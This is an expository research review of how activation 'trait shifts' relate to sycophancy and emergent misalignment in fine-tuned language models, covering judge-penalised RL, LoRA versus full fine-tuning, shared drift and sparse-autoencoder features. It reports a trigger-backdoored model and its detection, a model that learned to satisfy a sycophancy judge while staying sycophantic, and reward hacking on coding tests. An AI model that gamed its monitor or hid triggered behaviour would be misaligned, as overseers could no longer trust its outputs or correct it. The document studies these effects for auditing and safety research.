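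Ordinary changes of tone can also trigger a trait. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often a model agreed sycophantically under three framings of the prompt. The rate was 93% when the framing was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it addressed an expert. An average trait shift measured on neutral prompts would have poorly predicted how this model responds to people who write casually.

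One improvement is to look at the whole distribution of projections. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this for training data by scoring each example by its projection onto a sycophancy direction. It reports both the average and the share of examples below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile of a neutral reference set, because a small sycophantic group can disappear in the average. The same approach would work for a fine-tuned model's answers if some of the test prompts trigger the trait.

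An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may still find prompts that resemble it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a model to misbehave when a prompt expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter, then looks for unusual differences in activations between models. Prompts that merely discussed Harry Potter scored 6.09 standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional franchise scored 5.01, though neither group contained the trigger. Because this method looks for unusual processing in general, it could direct an auditor to the right kind of prompt, and a trait direction could then help identify what has changed.

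### Training against a sycophancy judge

Su and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues both used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The link between shift and behaviour might be weaker here. Learning to imitate sycophantic text requires a model to strengthen whatever internal processing produces such text, but a model that loses reward whenever a judge detects sycophancy only has to write text that the judge doesn't mark down.

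A student's final project for a Stanford University course tested this directly. It covers only one model, one trait and one task, but it is unusually relevant because it measures both the judge's score and the projection before and after training. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The student computed a sycophancy direction from five pairs of system prompts and 40 questions, many about contested opinions, and read the activations at layer 20 of 28. To check the direction, the student added it, multiplied by two, to the activations while the model wrote. On 20 separate questions, the judged sycophancy rose from 4 to 90 and the answers remained coherent.

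The training task used 1,000 science questions, each with two answers. In each prompt, the user said they were pretty sure of the wrong answer. The model briefly explained its reasoning and then chose. GPT-4.1-mini graded how far the explanation deferred to the user's belief, with 0 for ignoring or opposing it, 50 for acknowledging it but arguing for a different conclusion, and 100 for accepting it.

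The student compared two rewards. One was simply 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The other subtracted a penalty for judged sycophancy:

reward = correct − (judge score) / 100

The model wrote four answers to each question, and training favoured those with above-average rewards for that question. Suppose all four answers are correct, but two have a judge score of 0 and two have a score of 50. Under the correctness reward, all four earn 1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the penalty, the answers scored 0 still earn 1 but those scored 50 earn 0.5, so training pushes the model toward the less deferential pair.

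After 200 training steps, each model answered 200 held-out questions. The student trained the penalised version twice, with different random seeds. The changes from the original model were as follows.

| Reward | Correct answers | Judge score | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 points | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| With sycophancy penalty, first seed | +5.0 points | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| With sycophancy penalty, second seed | +8.0 points | −7.48 | +0.216 |

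Rewarding correctness alone slightly lowered the judge's sycophancy score and did not significantly change the projection (−0.06). With the penalty, the judge's score fell further, but the projection rose above the original model's, indicating more sycophancy rather than less. The projection also rose at all four other layers the student checked, in both runs, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of layer 20.

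These effects are small. Across prompts, the original model's projections had a standard deviation of 2.22, so the two increases amount to about 0.13 and 0.10 standard deviations. If the projections follow a bell curve, a random answer from the first penalised model would have a higher projection than a random answer from the original only about 54% of the time. The change in the judge's score also varied widely between prompts, from about −100 to +90.

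The p-values for the increases, below 0.001 and 0.01, give some confidence that these two models differ from the original on questions of this kind. They are weaker evidence of the penalty's general effect, because only two training runs used the penalty and only one did not. The penalised models may also have changed more overall, because the penalty gives the model something to learn from whenever its four answers differ in tone, even if they are equally correct. A run with a penalty for something irrelevant, such as commas, would help to show whether the rise has anything to do with sycophancy.

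### Separating the text from the weights

The student separated the effect of new answers from the effect of new processing by having both models read the same text. If P(model, answers) is the average projection when a model reads a set of answers, the total shift splits into two parts:

change due to text = P(original, new answers) − P(original, old answers)

change due to weights = P(trained, new answers) − P(original, new answers)

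In the first penalised run, the total shift was +0.29 when the trained model read its own answers. The text the model wrote accounted for +0.32, leaving −0.03 for the change in weights, which is indistinguishable from noise.

The new weights made the model write those answers, but the trained model processes them almost exactly as the original does. Anyone with the answers and the original model could have measured the increase without the trained model's activations. The projection was effectively a second way of grading the answers, and its result conflicted with the first grader's.

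Researchers could use this check on other experiments, such as the trigger experiment, by removing the trigger and giving the evil answers to the original Qwen model. If its projection were nearly as high as the fine-tuned model's, the rise would mostly reflect malicious wording. If it were much lower, the fine-tuned model would be in a different internal state while it writes. The student's audit can't show how much of the correlation across fine-tuned models comes from wording, since it covers one lightly trained model, and the weights may contribute more when a model has learned from thousands of openly malicious or flattering answers.

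### Which measure to believe

One explanation is that the projection detects sycophancy that the judge misses. The same model, with the same rubric, set the reward and scored the held-out answers, so training could have taught the student's model phrasing that this judge grades leniently. In a similar case that the project recounts, Hadida and colleagues (2026) penalised sycophancy in a model's written reasoning, and the model learned to write reasoning that satisfied the judge while its final answers remained sycophantic. In the student's models, too, the most deferential behaviour hardly improved. The penalty mainly moved answers from the middle of the judge's scale to the bottom, and most answers that scored near 100 stayed there.

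The models' answers, however, suggest that the penalised models gave in to the user less often, although the differences are small. The user was always wrong and there were only two options, so each correct answer contradicted the user. The penalised models gave 10 and 16 more correct answers out of 200 than the original did, compared with 7 more for the model trained on correctness alone. If the penalised models did become more sycophantic, as the projection indicates, the change must be in the wording of their explanations.

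I find it more plausible that the projection was responding to something else.

The system prompts used to derive the sycophancy direction call for agreement, praise, validation and flattery, while the judge's rubric in this task covers only deference to a stated belief. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a user's false claim, and sycophantic praise, where it flatters the user, as separate behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites evidence that the two are separable inside language models. If a model contradicted its users more often while becoming warmer toward them, the judge's score would fall, but the model's activations could still move further along a direction that mixes agreement with praise.

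There is some evidence against this version of the explanation. The student first scored the short factual explanations in this task with a general sycophancy rubric that covers flattery and validation, and the scores were near zero. There was little open flattery to begin with, so any increase in warmth would have to be subtle. The direction may instead respond to features largely unrelated to sycophancy, such as the length or format of an explanation. It is also unclear how the student built the direction, because the project's main text describes averaging activations over the answer, while its appendix describes using only the last token. If the appendix is correct, the direction and the later measurements come from different positions in the text.

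Other work also suggests that a sycophancy direction captures more than sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that a direction built from a difference of means captured agreement in general, including agreement with users who are right. Sycophancy can also change through other directions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced it in two models by adding role vectors, which researchers had extracted without sycophancy in mind. A model's judge score for sycophancy can therefore fall without a drop in its projection onto the sycophancy direction.

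The student also tried penalising the projection along with the judge's score, but the two measures still did not agree. Bhalla and colleagues had a related difficulty with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. They added a term to the training signal to reduce sycophancy and gradually increased its weight. This only returned sycophancy to roughly its level before this training, and high weights reduced the model's accuracy on general benchmarks. The same approach did strengthen traits that had a clean, separable representation in the preference data, which suggests that general sycophancy may be especially difficult to isolate.

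Activations can still move with behaviour under reinforcement learning. The project describes an experiment by Wu and Tang (2026), who used the same training algorithm on coding tasks where models could earn reward by exploiting the test environment. The models' activations along a direction for taking shortcuts moved the same way as their use of shortcuts. But those models earned reward through the behaviour, whereas the student's models lost reward when a judge detected the behaviour in their text.

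Human ratings could help decide between the explanations. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has a questionnaire that separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters could apply it to answers from the original and penalised models without knowing which model wrote them. If obsequiousness had risen while agreement had fallen, both the projection and the judge would have picked up real changes. If none of the three had risen, the increase in the projection would probably have little to do with sycophancy.

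## The same data under different training methods

Drake and Eberstadt compared two training methods on the same data, so the data could not explain differences between the resulting models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. LoRA made the model misbehave and moved its activations toward a misalignment direction. Full fine-tuning caused almost no misbehaviour and moved the activations away from that direction.

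### LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt trained the base and chat versions of the model, using one pass through the data and the same plain-text template for both. As a control, they trained further models on safe answers to the same coding requests. The LoRA adapters had rank 32. Each model answered eight questions unrelated to code, usually giving 800 answers in total, and the researchers calculated the share of all answers, including incoherent ones, that were misaligned.

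Their direction stands for misalignment in general, not for a single trait such as sycophancy.

| Starting model | Training data | Method | Misaligned answers | Drift cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Insecure code | LoRA | 3.41% | +0.11 |
| Chat | Insecure code | Full | 0.34% | −0.10 |
| Chat | Secure code | LoRA | about 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Chat | Secure code | Full | about 0.2% | −0.05 |
| Base | Insecure code | LoRA | 1.84% | +0.15 |
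| Base | Insecure code | Full | 0.06% | −0.07 |
| Base | Secure code | LoRA | about 0.4% | −0.01 |
| Base | Secure code | Full | about 0.1% | 0.00 |

The rates combine several training runs with different random seeds, while each cosine comes from one run. The secure-code rates are approximate, since they come from subtracting the reported differences between the two datasets.

Only the two LoRA models trained on insecure code have a clearly positive cosine, and they have the highest rates of misaligned answers. These rates are low, however, and the chat model's excess over its secure-code control is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 6.28 percentage points. Under full fine-tuning, the interval is −0.06 to 0.47 percentage points, and the rate stayed near zero with all four seeds.

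The cosine does less well at comparing the two LoRA models. The base model has the larger cosine but gives misaligned answers only about half as often. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a base model can represent the misalignment direction without reliably expressing it in coherent answers. If so, the same cosine means different things for different starting models, which is another reason to calculate a separate correlation for each.

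The two methods also used different learning rates, 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. To check whether this mattered, the researchers tried full fine-tuning at rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and for up to three passes through the data. At most 1.6% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned. They also tested whether full fine-tuning had changed the weights too much, by penalising the distance from the original weights. Even the strongest penalty left the misalignment rate at 1.12%, although it stopped the model from learning to write insecure code.

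A model trained on code often answers ordinary questions in code, which could hide misalignment that would show in prose. Drake and Eberstadt checked for this in a model made by fully fine-tuning the code-specialised version of Qwen2.5-32B. Asking it to reason step by step raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%, but at most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned. Each sample had only 38 to 129 coherent prose answers.

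The misalignment direction came from the LoRA models that became misaligned, which partly explains why their cosines with it are positive. This doesn't affect the other models' values. Full fine-tuning on insecure code produced too few misaligned answers to compute a separate direction, so we can't tell whether the same contrast would appear along a direction that didn't come from LoRA.

### Changing the rank

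Drake and Eberstadt also varied the LoRA rank, keeping the chat model and the insecure-code data the same.

| Method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Drift cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | no figure given |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | no figure given | −0.10 |

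The rate and the cosine both fall as the rank rises. The decline also appears among prose answers alone, so it isn't just a result of high-rank models answering more often in code. Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank adapter uses an existing misaligned persona as a shortcut, which a method with more freedom doesn't need.

The paper doesn't explain why the rate at rank 32 is 5.1% here but 3.41% in the main comparison. The most likely reason is that the 3.41% combines several training runs, while the rate at each rank comes from only one. For a single model, a rate of 5.1% over 800 answers has a 95% interval of about 3.8% to 6.9%, and training with another seed adds more variation. One seed, for example, produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers.

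That seed is some evidence against the predictive claim. Over five seeds, the raw trait shift under LoRA averaged 8.6 ± 1.4 for the base model and 7.9 ± 1.2 for the chat model, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for the secure-code controls. If the ± figures are standard deviations, none of the five values for either model can be more than two standard deviations from the average, so the model that hardly misbehaved must have had a shift of at least 5.5, far above the controls. Models trained in the same way can apparently have similar shifts but quite different rates of misbehaviour, although this is based on only one run.

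Across the four rows with both figures, the correlation between cosine and misalignment rate is 0.87. Four points are too few to establish much, especially since both quantities fall with rank. The best-fit line predicts an impossible rate of −1.1% for full fine-tuning.

An earlier experiment found a different pattern. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) trained the code-specialised Qwen model on the same data at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Misalignment started low, peaked at around rank 50 and then fell. The rates were only about 2%, and two questions accounted for most of the effect, so the position of the peak is uncertain. To save memory, Cundy stored the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192, which may have affected those results. Still, the experiment makes it doubtful that misalignment always falls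 steadily from rank 1. Cundy didn't measure activations, so we don't know whether the trait shift would have peaked at the same rank.

The drift cosine falls toward zero as LoRA rank rises, but its change of sign under full fine-tuning seems to have a cause other than higher rank. Drake and Eberstadt reduced the weight changes from full fine-tuning to a chosen rank by keeping only their largest components. Even these components moved the model away from the misalignment direction, with a drift cosine of −0.12 at rank 1 and −0.08 at rank 32. A rank-32 LoRA model had a cosine of +0.14 in the same test.

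### Raw shift or cosine?

The raw shift gives a different impression of the same models. At rank 1 the drift has a length of about 88 and a shift of +15.1 along the misalignment direction. Under full fine-tuning the length is about 154 and the shift is −16.1. The cosines are then

15.1 / 88 ≈ +0.17

−16.1 / 154 ≈ −0.10

The raw shifts suggest that full fine-tuning moved the model about as far away from misalignment as rank-1 LoRA moved it toward misalignment. The cosines show that this movement accounted for about 1% of the drift's squared length under full fine-tuning, compared with 3% under rank-1 LoRA, because the overall drift was larger under full fine-tuning.

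Both descriptions are correct, and in this experiment they put the methods in the same order. At rank 32, the raw shift of +8.8 and the cosine of +0.11 imply a drift length of about 79, not far from the length at rank 1. The raw shift and the cosine therefore support similar conclusions within LoRA, and the difference between them matters mostly when the comparison includes full fine-tuning.

The choice can matter a lot for other models. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured how activations at the last prompt token shifted along seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy. They took these directions from the original models, which avoids the circularity in Drake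 and Eberstadt's directions.

In Llama and Gemma, training on correct solutions to school mathematics problems moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, at least within the space of these seven traits. The models trained on medical advice moved further. A measure of direction alone would barely distinguish the harmless models from the harmful ones. Drake and Eberstadt have a good reason to correct for the size of the drift when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, but here that correction would remove the difference in distance that separates the two groups.

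### What a negative shift predicts

Across four seeds of the chat model, full fine-tuning gave an average drift cosine of −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on the secure code used as a control. The difference of −0.008 is much smaller than its uncertainty of 0.032, so the movement away from misalignment seems to come from the training method and not from the security of the code. The negative cosine is therefore doubtful evidence that full fine-tuning made the model safer.

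LoRA fine-tuning on secure code left the cosine near zero. That model and the two with negative cosines all gave almost no misaligned answers, so the relation between cosine and behaviour appears to flatten below zero. A developer who measured a cosine of −0.07 couldn't conclude that the model was better behaved than one at zero, or tell which of the two datasets had produced that value.

The prediction could still be right, because a rate of misaligned answers can't fall below zero. The models with negative cosines may have become less inclined to misbehave without the eight questions detecting it. The log-probability margin that Nadaf uses could help detect such a change, since it can keep falling after the misaligned answers have disappeared. Another test would start with a model that already misbehaves and train it on secure code, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. If the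 negative shift matters for behaviour, full fine-tuning should reduce the misbehaviour more.

A measurement of the weight changes fits the observed behaviour somewhat better. Drake and Eberstadt calculated how strongly each method's weight changes project onto the misalignment direction compared with a random direction. For the chat model, the ratio was 3.7 for LoRA on insecure code, 1.7 for LoRA on secure code and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either dataset. Only the first of these four models misbehaved, and the other three have similar ratios. However, the measurement uses the same LoRA-derived direction, so it isn't independent support.

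### Other training data and model sizes

Some kinds of harmful data still make a model misaligned under full fine-tuning. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter chat model on bad medical advice, 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. Averaged over the base and chat models, the share of misaligned answers was 13.9% after training on risky financial advice and 6.4% after training on recommendations of extreme sports. How openly harmful the training answers were didn't determine the result, since independent ratings judged the sports advice the most openly harmful of the three.

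These cases matter for the predictive claim because they suggest that the sign of the shift doesn't depend only on the method. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice moved the activations toward misalignment, much further than it moved them along an unrelated direction. The change in activations again agreed with the change in behaviour.

Putting all the datasets on one graph is harder because each kind of bad advice has its own misalignment direction. After rescaling the activation space to even out its variation, Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine similarity of 0.27 between the directions from insecure code and bad medical advice, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs among the four datasets. Directions from different training runs on insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. An auditor who used the insecure-code direction to check a model trained on financial advice might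 miss most of what had changed.

Model size also matters. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA on insecure code gave misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did produce emergent misalignment at 7 billion parameters, at a rate of about 24%. Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also didn't show the usual difference between insecure code and its educational version, so insecure code may be a poor test of emergent misalignment at that size.

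The results also vary between model families. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on insecure code and found 1.7% misaligned answers, compared with 0.5% for its control, although the model had learned to write insecure code about twice as often. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning on this dataset may therefore be specific to Qwen2.5-32B.

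Nghiem and colleagues provide further reason for caution. In their smaller models, misalignment rose with LoRA rank, from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. They did one run for each combination of model, dataset and rank. Full fine-tuning on risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice gave rates between 17% and 37%. The drift under full fine-tuning also pointed in nearly the same direction as under LoRA, with a median cosine similarity of 0.98 and a minimum of 0.91. High similarities are easier to reach with only seven traits, since two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.3, but these values are still far above chance. They saw no sign of the reversal that Drake and Eberstadt found.

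### Carrying a prediction from one method to the other

Nghiem and colleagues also tested their predictions on datasets they had not used for fitting, as a predictive claim requires. For each of their four models, they used LoRA runs on four datasets to fit a formula that estimates the misalignment rate from the seven trait shifts. They then applied it to 468 checkpoints saved during LoRA runs on three new datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its misalignment rate was above 6%. The best version of the formula missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. The checkpoints are far from independent, because they came from only 36 training runs.

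The formula did less well when it used only an "evil" direction, made by a method like Chen and colleagues'. It missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones. The evil direction clearly carried information about misalignment, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.939. But in this test it ranked the checkpoints no better than the total length of the drift, which ignores direction and had an area of 0.959.

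Nghiem and colleagues then applied the seven-trait formula, without refitting it, to models trained by full fine-tuning. It still ranked the checkpoints well, with an area under the curve of 0.93, and raised no false alarms. But it missed 21.7% of the dangerous checkpoints because its estimates were too low. One likely reason is that the drift reached its final size within 10 training steps under full fine-tuning, compared with about 60 under LoRA. Lowering the alarm threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but choosing that threshold required already knowing the misalignment rates. A developer who switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning would need to measure misalignment rates in some new training runs before relying on the formula's estimates.

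## What else the activation shift contains

In Nghiem and colleagues' test, the total length of the drift ranked dangerous checkpoints slightly better than the shift along an "evil" direction did. Total length ignores direction, so it can rank checkpoints this well only if many other things change along with the trait. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank-32 LoRA model, only about 1% of the drift's squared length lay along the misalignment direction. Some of the remaining drift is common to all fine-tunes of a model, and some reflects the subject of the training data. The trait direction can also cover more than one trait, or change as the model changes.

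### Drift that all fine-tunes share

An appendix to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* measures the common part directly. The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without chat training, each on answers that showed a different trait. They ran 50 neutral prompts through every copy, averaged the activations at layer 31, and subtracted the original model's average.

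The cosine was positive for all 276 pairs of the 24 drifts, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. If the drifts contained only the trained traits, one would expect some of them to point in opposite directions. A shared component made up about 52% of each drift's length, so two drifts with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.27.

The researchers next removed the shared component and examined pairs of traits that appeared to be opposites in the models' behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. These pairs were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs (p = 0.68). The comparison is with random pairs because removing the average makes the remaining vectors sum to zero, which leaves a typical pair pointing slightly apart. The researchers had also sorted the traits into six groups by how their scores rose and fell together. Only one group,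 centred on empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

The experiment used an earlier dataset and an earlier list of traits than the paper's main results. The main analysis finds three groups of traits where the earlier one found six, so the failure to recover five of the six may be due as much to those groups as to the activations. The "opposites" were also different traits. A stricter test would train one model to be more honest and another to be less honest, then check whether their drifts point in opposite directions. The experiment also did not project the drifts onto trait directions, so its result doesn't contradict the correlation between trait shift and trait score.

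In fact, a shared component need not affect that correlation at all. Write each model's drift as m + e, where m is the shared component and e is specific to the model. With a trait direction v of length 1,

trait shift = m · v + e · v

The first term is the same for every model, so it doesn't change the correlation. But if m overlaps with v, a harmless fine-tune will also show a trait shift, and a developer who has only one fine-tuned model may mistake that shift for a change in character. The shared component can also grow with the amount of training, and would then affect the correlation too.

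### The way back to the base model

Drake and Eberstadt identified much of the shared drift in their chat models. They subtracted the base model's mean activation from the chat model's to get an axis for what chat training had changed. A negative cosine with this axis means that fine-tuning moved the model back toward the base.

The drifts of all four fine-tunes of the chat model had a cosine between −0.75 and −0.80 with this axis, whether they used insecure or secure code and LoRA or full fine-tuning, so between 56% and 64% of each drift's squared length lay along it. Only the LoRA model trained on insecure code misbehaved noticeably, so moving back toward the base model was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tunes that started from the base model moved less along the axis and showed no consistent pattern.

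Part of the common movement may come from the experiment's format. Drake and Eberstadt trained every model on plain text without the usual chat markers, which could push a chat model toward the base model regardless of what the text contained. Geometry may also contribute. If the mean activations of the base, chat and fine-tuned models were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine would be −0.5.

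The base axis is almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.04 for the chat model. Even that small overlap can matter, because the drift's cosines with the misalignment direction are small too. A drift cosine of −0.78 with the base axis could shift the cosine with the misalignment direction by about 0.78 × 0.04 ≈ 0.03 either way, compared with an average of −0.07 for full fine-tuning on insecure code. But this overlap can't explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning differed, because LoRA on secure code moved just as far toward the base and still had a cosine of about zero with the misalignment direction.

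The shared component in the 24 Qwen3-8B-Base models must be something else, since they started as base models with nothing to return to. They may all have learned the format and tone of the training answers, though the researchers did not test this.

Shared drift can also change a model's behaviour. In a newer experiment, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* scored three models on 24 traits after training them on each trait in turn. One of them, the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, tended to change in the same ways whatever the target trait was. It showed less care for the user, complied with more harmful requests and claimed more often to be sentient. Across the 24 traits, its average changes correlated with the difference between the base model and the chat model, with a rank correlation of 0.88, or 0.72 after controlling for each trait's starting level.

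The researchers also trained the models on neutral datasets, which were not meant to bring out any particular trait. Qwen3.5-9B changed in the same three ways, but less. Its score for caring about the user fell by 0.34 standardised units, compared with an average of 0.99 when the training targeted another trait.

Shared drift is therefore a serious alternative to the trait shift as a predictor. The researchers predicted a new supervised fine-tune's side effect on one trait by averaging the effects of training the same model on other traits. Over all three models, these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the measured side effects, although they used no information about the new run's target trait. If a customer-service model becomes less caring after fine-tuning, the particular training data may explain little of the change.

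### Which features move

Researchers can also study what a shift contains by splitting the activations into many small parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to sarcasm and another to the start of a numbered list.

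Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used such dictionaries on four chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each model with LoRA on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained a matching copy on good advice from the same field. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while the matching copies almost never did. The researchers then ran 44 prompts through both versions and computed, for each feature,

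feature shift = (mean activation in the harmful version) − (mean activation in the harmless version)

This comparison removes much of the shared drift and the effect of the subject, because both versions had LoRA training on the same field.

Between 7% and 27% of the features shifted at all, under either kind of training. The dictionaries hold at least 131,000 features, so even 7% is more than 9,000. The percentages depend on the prompts. In the Llama and Qwen dictionaries, only 64 features are active at any one token, so many of the features that did not shift may never have been active in the 44 prompts.

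Vetter and colleagues read the labels of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most of these features had no apparent connection with alignment and tracked things like the structure of a conversation, the layout of a prompt or the presence of particular tokens. So even the difference between a harmful and a harmless fine-tune on the same subject consists largely of changes in things other than character.

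All four models still showed a recognisable pattern. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers, since prompt structure dominated the early layers and output structure dominated the later ones. This somewhat supports the usual practice of measuring trait shifts in the middle of the model or a little later.

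When Vetter and colleagues steered the models with about 30 promising features each, the features that had shifted furthest were no better at producing misalignment than the others. A trait direction combines many features into one number, and the biggest contributions may come from features with little influence on the behaviour.

### Traces of the subject

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves traces of that subject in its activations, even when the model reads unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed this for 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Six of the models had emergent misalignment, and most of the others had learned false facts from invented documents.

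The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each fine-tuned model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret each average difference, they inserted it into the model when the model was about to repeat a word, and recorded which words the model predicted instead. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top predictions included "stocks", "investments" and "options". At the most informative of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data, depending on the model.

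A GPT-5 agent received these readings, along with answers the model had written while being steered with the same differences. The agent could also send the model five prompts, and it identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without any information from activations succeeded in only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can reduce its training loss by representing finance all the time. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the activation difference and replaced it with the same component from the original model. This worsened predictions on the training documents in all three models they tested and improved predictions on ordinary web text in two. The improvement is what one would expect if those models had been representing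 the training subject even in unrelated text.

The traces shrank when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the training set reduced them substantially, and when the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. In some models, the mixing also weakened what the training was supposed to teach. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

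Studies of emergent misalignment use narrow datasets such as bad medical advice and insecure code, so a good part of the drift in those models probably represents medicine or code. A trait direction that comes from answers on many subjects, as in Bhalla and colleagues' procedure, should overlap little with any one subject. A direction that comes from a narrowly trained model is more likely to overlap with that model's subject. Minder and colleagues also found that later positions in a text generally carried less information about the training data, so measurements on the first tokens may overstate how much of the subject remains in an average over a whole answer.

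One of their models is an exception. It acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, which a model with the same preference had generated. The readings included "cat" and "kitty", although no training example mentioned cats, so here the activation difference revealed the acquired preference rather than the subject of the data.

### One behaviour, several directions

Drake and Eberstadt's misalignment directions from four kinds of harmful data have little in common after whitening, which rescales the activation space to even out its variation. The directions from risky financial advice and from extreme sports, for example, had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and only 0.04 after it. This suggests that misalignment is not a single trait with a single direction, which should give much the same vector however a model became misaligned.

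In the usual form of whitening, one first measures the variation over many texts and records it in a covariance matrix, Σ. Each vector v then becomes

v′ = Σ^(−1/2) · v

This shrinks the parts of v along directions where activations vary a lot and enlarges the parts along directions where they vary little. The cosine is then calculated as before.

Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers, and that the first typically varies by 10 from text to text while the second varies by 1, independently of the first. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Whitening divides the first number by 10 and the second by 1, so the directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. The original similarity came entirely from the first number, which varies more across all texts, while the directions have opposite signs in the second.

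Drake and Eberstadt have good evidence that the differences between directions aren't just noise magnified by whitening, which would make any two directions look unrelated. When they computed each direction separately from two halves of the answers, the two versions agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.98. Directions from separate training runs on insecure code also stayed far more similar than directions from different kinds of data. The training method doesn't seem to explain the differences either. The closest pair was insecure code and bad medical advice, even though the insecure-code direction came from LoRA and the other three came from full fine-tuning.

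The differences may partly reflect subject matter. If a model trained on financial advice mentions money more often when it misbehaves, its direction will reflect finance as well as misalignment. The traces that Minder and colleagues found make this plausible. Comparing misaligned and aligned answers that mention the same things would help separate subject matter from misalignment.

The trait shift is normally computed from unwhitened activations, where the financial and sports directions have a cosine of 0.57. A model that moved 10 units along the financial direction, and nowhere else, would therefore show a shift of 5.7 along the sports direction. An auditor might conclude that it had acquired the same kind of misalignment as the sports model, although the two directions have almost nothing in common after whitening. Whitening doesn't prove that the shared part is harmless, since a direction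 along which activations vary a lot may still influence what the model writes.

### Does a direction keep its meaning?

A trait direction from the original model is useful after fine-tuning only if it still represents the same trait in the changed model. Pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, is a severe test of this because it changes a model far more than fine-tuning does. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed the directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints.

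The first usable directions appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, about as soon as the model could write coherent text. These early directions had a cosine of about 0.3 with the directions at the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees, and the similarity then rose steadily. Yet early directions still increased the traits when added to the activations of the finished chat model. The traits developed at different rates. Evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results overall.

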